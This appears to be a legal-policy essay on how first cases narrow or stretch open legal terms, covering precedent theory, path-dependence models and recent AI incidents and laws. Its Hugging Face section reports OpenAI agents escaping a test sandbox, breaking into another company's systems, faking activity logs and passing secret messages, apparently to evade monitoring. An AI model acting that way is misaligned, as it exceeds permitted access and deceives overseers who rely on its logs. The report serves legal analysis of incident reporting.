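Poland had a stronger case, based on physical damage, for calling a cyber attack a use of force. On 29 December 2025 attackers struck about thirty wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. They left some control equipment unusable, but electricity and heat continued to flow. Under the Tallinn experts' minimum standard, damaged equipment would be enough to make the attack a use of force. Polish ministers blamed Russia and called the attack sabotage.

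## How a first case narrows a rule, and how long the effect lasts

Stuxnet physically damaged machines, and lawyers classifying a cyber operation still look first for physical damage. This makes NotPetya harder to call a use of force. Other open terms have the same problem. A first case can narrow a rule, so that harmful conduct falls outside it because it looks different from that case. People can also apply the formula from a first case to facts it never fitted. Psychology helps explain both effects, and simple mathematics gives a rough idea of how long they might last.

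### From one example to a category

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park. An ordinary car falls within the word's "core of settled meaning". Bicycles and roller skates fall in the surrounding "penumbra of debatable cases", where somebody has to decide whether the rule applies. Lon Fuller objected that even the core depends on the rule's purpose, and asked whether the ban would cover a working army truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial.

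An incident moves one set of facts into the core, and often other facts with it. If a court bans bicycles from the park because they endanger walkers, it has in effect banned motorcycles too. *The Binding Force of Law*, by Sigstad and Spamann, models this by treating the law as the set of all rules consistent with past decisions. Each decision eliminates some of those rules, so the penumbra can only shrink. But judges still choose the outcome they prefer wherever the remaining rules allow it, so the order of the cases can affect which way the law drifts.

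Hart's picture does not explain why some examples in the core come to mind before others. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. These prototype effects also influence what people infer. In a 1975 experiment, Lance Rips told people that one species of bird on an island had a disease and asked how many of the other birds would have it. People generalised more readily from typical species than from unusual ones.

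Lawyers have definitions and time to think, so these results may carry over only partly. But a lawyer with only one famous case to go on cannot tell whether it is typical, whereas people know that robins are typical birds because they have seen many kinds.

### Rules made from vivid cases

*Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (Schauer, 2006) argues that judges tend to mistake unusual cases for typical ones. A rule covers a class of future events, so whoever makes it has to estimate what those events will be like. The case in the courtroom is vivid and easy to recall, and people tend to overestimate how common such things are. This is the availability heuristic, which also leads people to overestimate the risk of a hurricane if there was one last week. The first case then becomes a reference point from which people adjust too little. Psychologists call this "anchoring", which is a narrower idea than the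 lasting legal effect of an incident. The judge also has to decide who wins, and may adopt whatever rule most directly gives the right result for these parties.

Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which a powerful Alabama official used a libel suit against supporters of the civil rights movement. The US Supreme Court responded with the "actual malice" rule, which makes it very hard for public officials to win such suits. He doubts that the same judges would have chosen this rule if they had been writing one for libel without a particular case before them, and notes that forty years later no other country had adopted it. But other countries also have different constitutions, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that the facts of the case shaped the rule. Schauer concedes that his examples may be unrepresentative and offers them only to show that the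 distortion can happen.

An experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon is closer to the problem of open terms. Rachlinski describes it in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, his reply to Schauer. Participants had to decide whether someone was liable for an allegedly defamatory message on an internet bulletin board, which depended partly on whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper. Participants who had read good things about the defendant tended to side with the defendant. They also changed their minds about whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper, although the defendant's character had no bearing on that question. In the same way, a hated culprit might affect how governments read a neutral word like "harm".

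Schauer thinks bodies able to survey many cases may be better placed to make rules. Rachlinski replies that legislatures make a different mistake, which he calls excess tailoring. In the late 1970s, chemical waste leaked into homes in the Love Canal neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York. Congress responded with a law that made past and present owners of a waste site, and anyone who had left waste there, strictly liable for cleaning it up. This suited Love Canal, where one solvent company was easy to identify. At many other sites, some of the companies were insolvent, so the few that remained had to pay too much. The law's cleanup standards also made sense for a residential street but were wasteful on empty land.

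Rachlinski compares this to overfitting in statistics, where an equation follows the details of one data set so closely that it predicts new data badly. Legislators have no equivalent of the tests statisticians use to measure how well an equation fits the data, and the stories that reach the national news are nearly always unusual. Schauer and Zeckhauser likewise warn that general rules increasingly follow notorious events that are unrepresentative of the wider problem.

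States that write a treaty after a disaster can choose almost any remedy, as legislators can, but like judges they are thinking about one event. They also have a practical reason to base the rule closely on the facts of that event, because delegations can agree more easily on an accident they all know about than on hypothetical ones that might cost some of them money. This helps explain why a treaty prompted by an accident involving a laden tanker covered only laden tankers.

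Emily Sherwin's *Judges as Rulemakers* also accepts the risks Schauer describes but suggests that his overall verdict may be too severe. Rachlinski's main defence of case law is that courts correct one another. An appeal court is further from the emotions of the trial, and courts in other places can try different rules. He worries most about the US Supreme Court, which has no higher or equal court to correct it. The ICJ has no court above it either. Other tribunals sometimes consider the same questions, but far fewer cases reach any of them than reach domestic courts.

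### Narrowing and stretching

The reason for a rule helps distinguish narrowing from stretching. The first case has narrowed the rule if a new case falls within the rule's reason but outside its words, as when an empty tanker leaks fuel onto a beach. People stretch the formula when they apply it to a case that fits its words but not its reason, as lawyers do when they apply Webster's test to a country fighting off an invasion.

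A rule usually narrows when drafters copy details of the incident into a definition or a list, because anyone who wants to avoid the rule can point to a listed detail that their own case lacks. The rules that stretch are usually short, general sentences that people can quote without the original facts. The same incident can have both effects. The smelter rule came to cover far more than fumes, yet some governments in the climate case still wanted to limit it to harm like the smelter's.

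Drafters can't avoid both narrowing and stretching just by choosing their words more carefully, because precision increases the risk of the first and vagueness increases the risk of the second. *Scope and precedent* (Clark, 2015) models a court that chooses between a precise rule, which controls few cases, and a vaguer one, which reaches more cases but makes their outcomes less certain.

### An urn with two readings

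The order of cases can matter even when neither reading of the rule is better. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, traces the concept to the idea that a small early advantage or a few random shocks could change the course of history. A simple model, the Pólya urn, shows how this can happen.

Suppose an urn contains two balls, one for a narrow reading of an open term and one for a broad reading. When a case arises, someone draws a ball at random and decides the case by that reading. They then return the ball with another of the same kind, which makes that reading more likely to be drawn in the next case.

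If the narrow reading wins the first case, it has two of the three balls. It then has a 2/3 chance of winning the second case, which would raise its share to 3/4, and a 1/3 chance of losing, which would lower its share to 1/2. Its expected share after the second case is therefore (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. The expected share stays at 2/3 however many cases follow, so the first win permanently raises it from 1/2 to 2/3.

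The 2/3 figure is an average over many possible histories. In any one history, the narrow reading's share gradually settles, possibly well above or below that average. The broad reading still has a one in four chance of ending up ahead.

A famous first case may count for more than an ordinary one. If it counts as eight cases, it adds eight balls, so its reading has nine of the ten balls. In general, a first case that counts as *w* cases gives its reading an expected share of (1 + *w*)/(2 + *w*).

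| Weight of the first case | Expected long-run share of its reading | Chance that the other reading ends up ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 1 in 16 |
| 8 | 9/10 | 1 in 512 |

A landmark case has less effect when it comes later. If ten ordinary cases have already split evenly, each reading has six balls, and a landmark that counts as eight cases raises its reading's share only from half to 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent.

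An earlier landmark is very hard for ordinary cases to undo. The other reading would have to win the next eight cases in a row to draw level, which has a chance of about 1 in 24,000. That run would take eight years at one case a year and eighty years at one a decade, and the Space Liability Convention has apparently had only one claim in over fifty years. A single rival landmark of the same weight would also be enough to draw level, and the next case has a one in ten chance of going the other way.

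The model leaves out most of what lawyers do. They argue about which reading is better, but in the urn a good reading has no advantage over a bad one. The urn also treats all cases as alike, so nobody can argue that a new case is different. No ball leaves the urn, although states amend treaties and courts sometimes overrule themselves. Every case in the urn produces a decision, but governments often settle or say nothing. The weight of eight is also assumed, since nobody has measured it. The model shows only how much an early accident could matter if repetition were the sole influence.

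Some evidence suggests that people repeat their earlier decisions. *Path Dependency in Jury Decision Making* examines more than 27,000 verdicts by over 900 juries at London's Old Bailey in the 18th and 19th centuries. After a guilty verdict, the chance that the same jury would convict in its next case rose by 6.7 to 14.1 per cent. The effect came mainly from the most recent case, whereas in the urn model the oldest case counts as much as the latest. If this is typical, the influence of a first case should fade fairly quickly unless something reminds people of it, such as a published judgment or the words of a treaty.

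### How the law keeps an early reading

Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001) identifies three kinds of path dependence in common-law systems, where courts follow earlier decisions. She calls the one closest to the urn "increasing returns," in which each decision makes the next more likely to take the same form. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges. New railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. A legal adviser has a similar reason to use a phrase that other governments already know.

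In Hathaway's "evolutionary" path dependence, sudden changes interrupt long quiet periods, and each change builds on what already exists. The treaties that followed disasters fit this pattern. The oil-liability rules borrowed from nuclear law, and the Chernobyl treaty copied its main test from guidelines that governments had ignored.

The "sequencing" kind depends on the order in which people consider their options. Suppose three equal groups of states choose between readings A, B and C by majority vote, two at a time. One group ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. If they vote on A against B first, A wins but then loses to C. If they vote on B against C first, B wins but then loses to A. The order of the votes changes the final reading even though nobody has changed their mind. American planners wanted a scientific satellite to fly before any spy satellite because they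 understood the value of order.

A rule becomes harder to change as more of the law comes to depend on it. Bell calls such a rule "embedded" in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*. Precedent can also hide the need for change. *The Path Dependence of the Law* points out that judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify their decision, so they may not notice that conditions have changed.

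A first case can be influential even though international courts do not have to follow their earlier decisions. *Judicial Precedents in Civil Law Systems* (Fon and Parisi) studies national courts in a similar position, where a single decision generally binds nobody and precedents gain force once a consistent line of cases develops. International disputes are so rare that a consistent line may take decades to appear, and until then governments and judges quote the one case they have.

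### When later cases correct the first

Some models are more optimistic because they let later judges learn from new facts. In *The Evolution of Common Law* (2006, final version 2007), Gennaioli and Shleifer study judges who cannot discard an earlier rule but can distinguish it, which means keeping the rule while adding a fact that the first judge ignored.

Their example is a dog that bites someone while off the lead. Two facts matter, the dog's aggressiveness and how crowded the place is, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The owner should be liable if the two add up to at least 1. But the first case raises only aggressiveness, so the first judge makes owners liable if their dog's aggressiveness is at least 0.5. This rule wrongly excuses the owner of a fairly gentle dog in a crowded playground and punishes the owner of a fierce dog in an empty forest. The rule gives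 the wrong answer in a quarter of all possible cases.

A later judge can add crowding to the rule. The best version makes owners of gentler dogs liable only where crowding is at least 0.75, and owners of fiercer dogs liable only where it is at least 0.25. The rule is then wrong in just one case in eight, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the judge is unbiased.

The model's formulas also show that a bad first case does lasting damage, even when a later judge corrects it as well as possible. If the first judge sets the threshold at 0.9, the rule is wrong in 41 per cent of cases. The best correction halves this to 20.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent after the better first case. The later judge has to build on the first threshold, and no further corrections are possible because the model has no more facts to add.

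Judges may also distinguish earlier cases for bad reasons. If the first judge made every owner liable, a biased successor could limit liability to extremely crowded places and practically abolish it. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that the law still improves on average, because opposite biases tend to cancel out and each new fact makes the rule more precise. But it becomes fully efficient only under implausibly strict conditions. Letting judges replace a rule altogether works less well. *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer 2007) finds that judges who overrule their predecessors produce unstable rules that rarely become efficient.

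*Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark 2017) describes a court that does not yet know the right rule. The court must learn the complicated relationship between facts and correct outcomes one case at a time, while announcing principles for later courts to use. The order of cases matters because early cases determine what the court knows when it states those principles. A senior court can reduce this problem by choosing cases from which it will learn something new. The ICJ cannot choose its cases, because it can hear only what states and UN bodies bring to it.

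*Learning the Law Together* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2023) offers the most hopeful result. In its model, the path the law takes depends on early cases, but the law eventually reaches the best rule. It gets there faster if people change their behaviour in response to earlier decisions, because later disputes then bring new information.

All these models depend on later cases, and Schauer gives a reason to expect too few. People mostly go to court when both sides think they might win. Once a decision has made the law clear, the side it disfavors has little reason to sue, even if the decision is clearly wrong, so the courts get few chances to correct it. The problem is worse between states, because the side that benefits from the rule can usually refuse to go to court.

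### What loosens a first case's hold

Amendment is the most direct remedy, but an amended treaty normally binds only the states that accept the change. A state that prefers the old version can decline to ratify the new one, so both can apply side by side for years. Even the uncontroversial ban on shooting at airliners took fourteen years to enter into force.

Some treaties speed this up by treating silence as acceptance. Under the 1992 version of the oil-liability treaty, an increase in the compensation limits is accepted unless a quarter of the parties object within eighteen months. In 2000, states agreed to raise the limits by about half, and the increase took effect in 2003. But the procedure applies only to the limits, so the parties cannot use it to change which ships the treaty covers, where the narrowing had been greatest.

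A contrary incident can give people a new standard example without any change to the rule's text. But nobody can arrange such an incident, and it has this effect only if it becomes public and the injured state is willing to explain its legal position. The governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya did not explain theirs. Schauer's caution applies here too, because the new case may be as unusual as the old one and push the rule too far the other way.

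Review clauses require states to re-examine a treaty on a fixed date, without waiting for a disaster. This is close to Schauer's suggestion that courts delay making a general rule until they have seen several cases. A review could consider minor incidents that never made the news, which would be a better sample than one famous case. But states usually have to agree before anything changes, so a government that benefits from the present wording can block a revision. A scheduled meeting also attracts much less public attention than a disaster. The re-examination of Europe's treaty ban on heritable gene editing ended with the text unchanged.

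Drafters can try to prevent narrowing from the start by using **definitions by effect**, which describe the harm instead of the object that caused it. Under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is one that can kill, incapacitate or permanently injure through its chemical action on living things, however it was made. The treaty prohibits such chemicals unless they are for permitted purposes, such as medicine or industry. It also lists particular chemicals, mainly for inspections.

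The Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, but the convention's general definition of a chemical weapon already covered it. States took more than twenty months to agree to add Novichok agents to the lists, and the ban applied throughout.

States are often reluctant to accept a definition this broad because they cannot predict what it will later require of them. Like the Chernobyl treaty, it also doesn't specify who decides whether the effect has occurred. If the definition were a list instead, other governments could at least check whether the item was on it.

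## AI incidents that have changed legal definitions, 2023 to 2026

The terms examined here come from US federal, California and EU law, so none defines an international prohibition. But they show how regulators and legislators react when an AI system causes a scandal. A faked phone call, the suicides of young chatbot users and the appearance of large numbers of sexualised images each preceded a new definition or a new reading of an old one. A break-in by AI agents exposed a gap in a fourth definition, which California has apparently not yet changed.

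### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call. On 2 February, 12 days after the call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, adopted a ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It published the ruling on 8 February.

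The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented or an exception applies. The FCC's ruling settled what those words cover without changing them. Congress wrote them long before software could hold a conversation, and a company could argue that such software was more like a live caller than a recording. The FCC had asked about this in an inquiry it opened in November 2023. In mid-January 2024, a few days before the fake Biden calls, the attorneys general of 26 states urged it to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. The FCC adopted that position and refused to exempt AI that works like a live agent. The calls therefore explain the timing of the ruling much better than its content.

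The ruling is also a fairly poor fit for the call. Voters heard a recording, so the call was "prerecorded" whether or not a cloned voice counts as "artificial". The main wrong in New Hampshire was deceiving voters, but the Act is mostly about consent. Using a cloned voice to lie about an election does not break this rule if the recipients agreed to receive such calls, though it may break others. A human impersonator speaking live does not use an artificial voice, but the rule does cover an honest sales call by a chatbot that imitates nobody.

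Regulators and prosecutors pursued Kramer under other laws. The FCC fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, and in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The same month, the US Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin v. McKesson* that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 Act in civil enforcement cases. A judge could now disagree with the FCC's 2024 ruling, but few are likely to, because "artificial" naturally describes a cloned voice.

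### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a character on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and later campaigned for a California bill, SB 243, which Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025.

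California's 2018 bot law only banned using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. SB 243 addresses users' attachment to chatbots. It defines a "companion chatbot" as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's "social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and must remind users they know to be minors to take breaks.

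There is good evidence linking the law to Setzer's death, because Padilla cited the death and Garcia spoke publicly for the bill. Raine's death cannot have prompted the bill, which was already before the legislature, but his parents' lawsuit came in the last weeks before the final votes and may have helped the bill pass.

The phrase about sustaining a relationship closely describes Setzer's use of Character.AI. Raine's case is a better test of whether the definition is too narrow, since he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The definition probably covers ChatGPT, because the word "capable" makes the developer's purpose less important. The law excludes bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so the exclusion does not cover a general chatbot that people also confide in. The definition has a clearer gap for chatbots that keep no memory of their users.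 Such a chatbot could do as much harm by giving a user dangerous advice in a single conversation, without sustaining any relationship.

Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. A federal judge had allowed her to argue that the app was a defective product, but the case settled before that argument went to trial. As with Cosmos 954, the settlement left the unclear legal term, in this case "product", undefined.

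### Grok and the EU's new prohibition

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026. A few days later, it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

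Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act already listed prohibited practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation, but the European Commission acknowledged that the Act did not ban systems that generate fake nudes. The Act did require labels on deepfakes, but a properly labeled fake nude would have met that requirement.

On 19 November 2025, about a month before the images spread, the Commission had already proposed a package of amendments to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. The package contained no ban on sexual images, so legislators added one. Members of the European Parliament approved the result by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July, and its new prohibitions have applied since 2 December.

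The new point (ba) of Article 5(1) bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or showing such a person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

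A further paragraph limits what companies that supply such systems are responsible for. They break the rule if producing this material is the system's "intended purpose", or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The first condition describes the "nudification" apps that had existed for years. Grok was a general chatbot, so a ban with only that condition would probably not have covered it. The second condition is the strongest sign of Grok's influence on the text, though some other phrases match the scandal less closely.

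| Words in the regulation | How well they match the Grok scandal |
|---|---|
| "generates or manipulates" | Well, since users altered real photographs, but older apps did the same |
| "user-facing functionalities" | Well, since anyone could request an edit in a public reply on X |
| "correct observed or reported misuse" | Well, since the images kept coming after people complained |
| "intimate parts" | Poorly, since many of the images showed people in bikinis or underwear |

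The mismatch in the last row arises because the regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, limit the ban to depictions of intimate parts, such as genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, or of explicit sexual activity. They expressly exclude realistic pictures of partly nude people whose intimate parts are not revealed. A chatbot that puts a stranger in a bikini without her consent, the familiar image of the scandal, may therefore still comply with point (ba). The drafters limited the ban this way because a wider one could have caught clothing apps that let people try on swimwear.

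The recitals that explain the ban refer to the spread of "nudification" applications and an "urgent need" for a prohibition, but they do not name Grok. If the test is whether drafters cited the incident, the link is weaker than the timing suggests, although the safeguards clause strengthens it somewhat.

The word "identifiable" in point (ba) excludes generators that produce explicit pictures of adults who do not exist, however realistic the pictures are. The rule protects dignity and privacy, which an imaginary person does not have. It is less clear whether a person is identifiable when a picture combines features of several real people, or hides the face but shows a tattoo that friends would recognise. The regulation does not specify who must be able to identify the person. EU data protection law treats people as identifiable even if they can be identified only indirectly, and a court could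 adopt that approach. Point (bb) does not require an identifiable person, because it uses the existing EU definition of child sexual abuse material, which covers realistic images of children who do not exist.

The amendment left another gap by not changing the definition of "deployer". The ban on using these systems applies to deployers, and the AI Act excludes anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity from that term. Most people who sent requests to Grok were probably acting in a personal capacity, so the ban on use would not cover them. National criminal law may cover them, because a 2024 EU directive already requires member states to criminalise making and then publicly sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm.

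### The Hugging Face break-in

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to stay inside an isolated OpenAI test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at hacking and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anyone, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

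California alleges that about 700 agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. It stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own experiments.

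California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, seemed designed for such an event. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident can meet the definition in any of four ways.

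1. **Access to model weights.** Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned. Unauthorised access to them counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so this alternative fails whatever the agents reached inside OpenAI.
2. **Catastrophic harm.** The incident must turn a "catastrophic risk" into actual harm. The kinds of conduct the law lists under that term include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control, both of which fit. But the harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Access to five datasets is nowhere near that.
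3. **Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but this alternative also requires death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception of the developer.** A model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". No injury is necessary.

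Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow was clearly right about the first three alternatives, but the fourth is a much closer call. An outside investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left one another secret messages, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring.

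The law's exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to make models hack, so the exclusion does not apply, although KQED reports that it expressly does. The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arguably it did, because hundreds of agents cooperated to attack another company. OpenAI could reply that stealing test answers is very different from killing fifty people. The law has no standard for deciding between these arguments.

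Snow's answer may matter more than an ordinary official comment because it seems to be the first public application of this definition to a major event. The next developer whose agents escape can cite the Hugging Face incident as one that California did not consider reportable. A first case can also anchor a term by becoming the standard example of what the term excludes.

### Why the threshold was so high

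An earlier bill, SB 1047, also by Senator Scott Wiener, would have set a lower threshold. It counted an event as an incident if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously without a user's request. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right that it would have been easier to apply, though OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had increased. SB 53 also became narrower before it passed. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the concessions the bill's supporters made to opponents, including dropping independent audits and "narrowing and refining various definitions".

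California's high threshold for reporting AI incidents is defensible, but the state may have been missing too much. The emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and a flood of minor reports could hide the serious ones. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A state agency could easily handle that many reports from one company. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua.

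At the August hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an Anthropic manager testified that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs after the Hugging Face attack and found three cases in which its own models had also entered the systems of real organisations. Someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, and the models treated those systems as part of the exercise. Under California's definition, Anthropic did not have to report these cases either.

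### An amendment modelled on the attack

On 21 August OpenAI, which supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, asked California to strengthen the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It proposed covering any model behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

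This wording closely follows the details of the July attack. The word "could" improves on the existing law because nobody would have to be hurt before it applied. But the wording might not cover an agent that wiped a hospital's records without reading them, since that would destroy information without compromising its confidentiality. It also might not cover an agent that took over a public website, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents reportedly did to a German site in May. The words "third party" would exclude an attack on the developer's own systems, even though the agents had also compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. If California had copied this sentence into law, it would have repeated the mistake of the oil treaties, which covered only laden tankers because the *Torrey Canyon* had been one.

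Some critics doubted OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the head of an AI control company who thought the cost of monitoring could protect established developers from smaller rivals. That is a reason to set the company-size threshold carefully, but it doesn't count against the definition. SB 53 already reserves some duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

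The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and apparently no such amendment passed. On 31 August the legislature approved a separate bill, SB 813, on independent assessments of AI safety risks (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026), but assessments do not change what counts as an incident. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety recommendations. At a hearing on SB 53 in late October, lawmakers promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still called for the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

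SB 53's own review mechanism may not help much, because it need not cover the definition of "critical safety incident." Every year, starting by January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers.

### The lawsuit

On 16 November California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack. The complaint's cover page cites the state's unfair competition law and its law of public nuisance, both of which use open terms much older than AI. The unfair competition claim is mainly about what OpenAI promised, so a court could decide it without saying anything new about AI. The state alleges that the company assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while ignoring signs that agents were escaping.

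The nuisance claim is more likely to produce a lasting definition. A public nuisance interferes with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people, but the agents broke into one company. The state therefore argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a connected computer, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". If a court agreed, unsafe testing could be a public nuisance before it had harmed many people. That definition would reach much further than SB 53's reporting rule. OpenAI will presumably answer that a possible attack on unknown people is too speculative to interfere with anyone's rights.

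*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company's first public response was that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a weak defence to a nuisance claim, since a factory owner cannot usually excuse smoke by pointing to other factories. It is a better argument for a general rule. A judgment against one company would provide such a rule only indirectly, and a settlement might not provide one at all.

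### Speed, existing drafts and narrowness

The four cases moved at very different speeds.

| Incident | Time until the legal text or reading changed | What already existed | Main gap in the current definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden call | 18 days | An open inquiry and a proposed reading | Deceptive calls by live human impersonators |
| Setzer's death | About 20 months | No bill at the time; one followed within a year | Harm without a continuing relationship |
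| Grok images | Just over six months | A package of amendments with no ban in it | Invented adults; people shown in bikinis |
| Hugging Face attack | No change by early December 2026 | The vetoed SB 1047 | Escapes that injure nobody and cause less than catastrophic damage |

The speed of these legal changes depended more on procedure and preparation than on the amount of harm. The fake Biden call was the least harmful of the four incidents by most measures and produced the quickest change, while a boy's death took the longest to produce a law. The FCC was fast because it could reinterpret an old statute by itself and had already collected comments. The EU needed agreement between Parliament and governments, but could attach its ban to a package that both wanted to finish before other parts of the AI Act took effect in August. California's legislators had about six weeks between the first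 reports of the Hugging Face attack and the end of their session, and nobody had an agreed amendment ready. The negotiators of the Chernobyl treaty also worked quickly because the 1985 guidelines had supplied most of the wording.

The quickest change is also the broadest, because the FCC applied a general word that Congress had chosen in 1991. The EU's drafters responded to a recent scandal by writing new text with much more specific limits.

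SB 53 is narrow for a different reason. Its drafters had no famous incident to copy, so they worked from imagined catastrophes with dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage. They thus avoided the distortion Schauer describes, in which one vivid case determines the rule. But they defined incidents by their effects and set the threshold so high that the first prominent escape fell below it. A reporting rule is meant to give the government warning before a catastrophe, but three of the four alternatives in SB 53's definition apply only after someone has been hurt or the catastrophe has happened.

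## Whether AI incidents could define international red lines

The legal definitions that changed after AI incidents between 2023 and 2026 apply only in the United States or the European Union. Campaigners and some governments also want red lines, which are international prohibitions on AI behaviours or uses that hold whatever the benefits. Their proposed wording depends on terms without a settled meaning, such as "meaningful human control". Autonomous weapons are the best test of whether incidents can settle what such terms mean, because these weapons have reportedly already killed people. The best-known loss-of-control incident involved companies in a single country.

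### The terms on offer

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profit groups, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The call urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, but it does not endorse any specific line and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

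The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at all their workshops. Their sample prohibitions show how much international talks on red lines would have to settle.

| Area | Sample wording | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" | Does an answer count if a textbook also gives it? |
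| Loss of control | Systems that "cannot be immediately terminated" once people lose "meaningful human control" | Does a developer have control if it could stop the system but has not noticed what it is doing? |
| Offensive cyber operations | "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | Is an escape from a test a release? |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Killing "without meaningful human control" | Must a person approve each target? |
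| Mass manipulation | Persuasive abilities that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" | Which experts, and who measures? |
| Children's safety | "hidden or manipulative interactions with minors" | Is it manipulative for a chatbot to tell a child it will miss them? |

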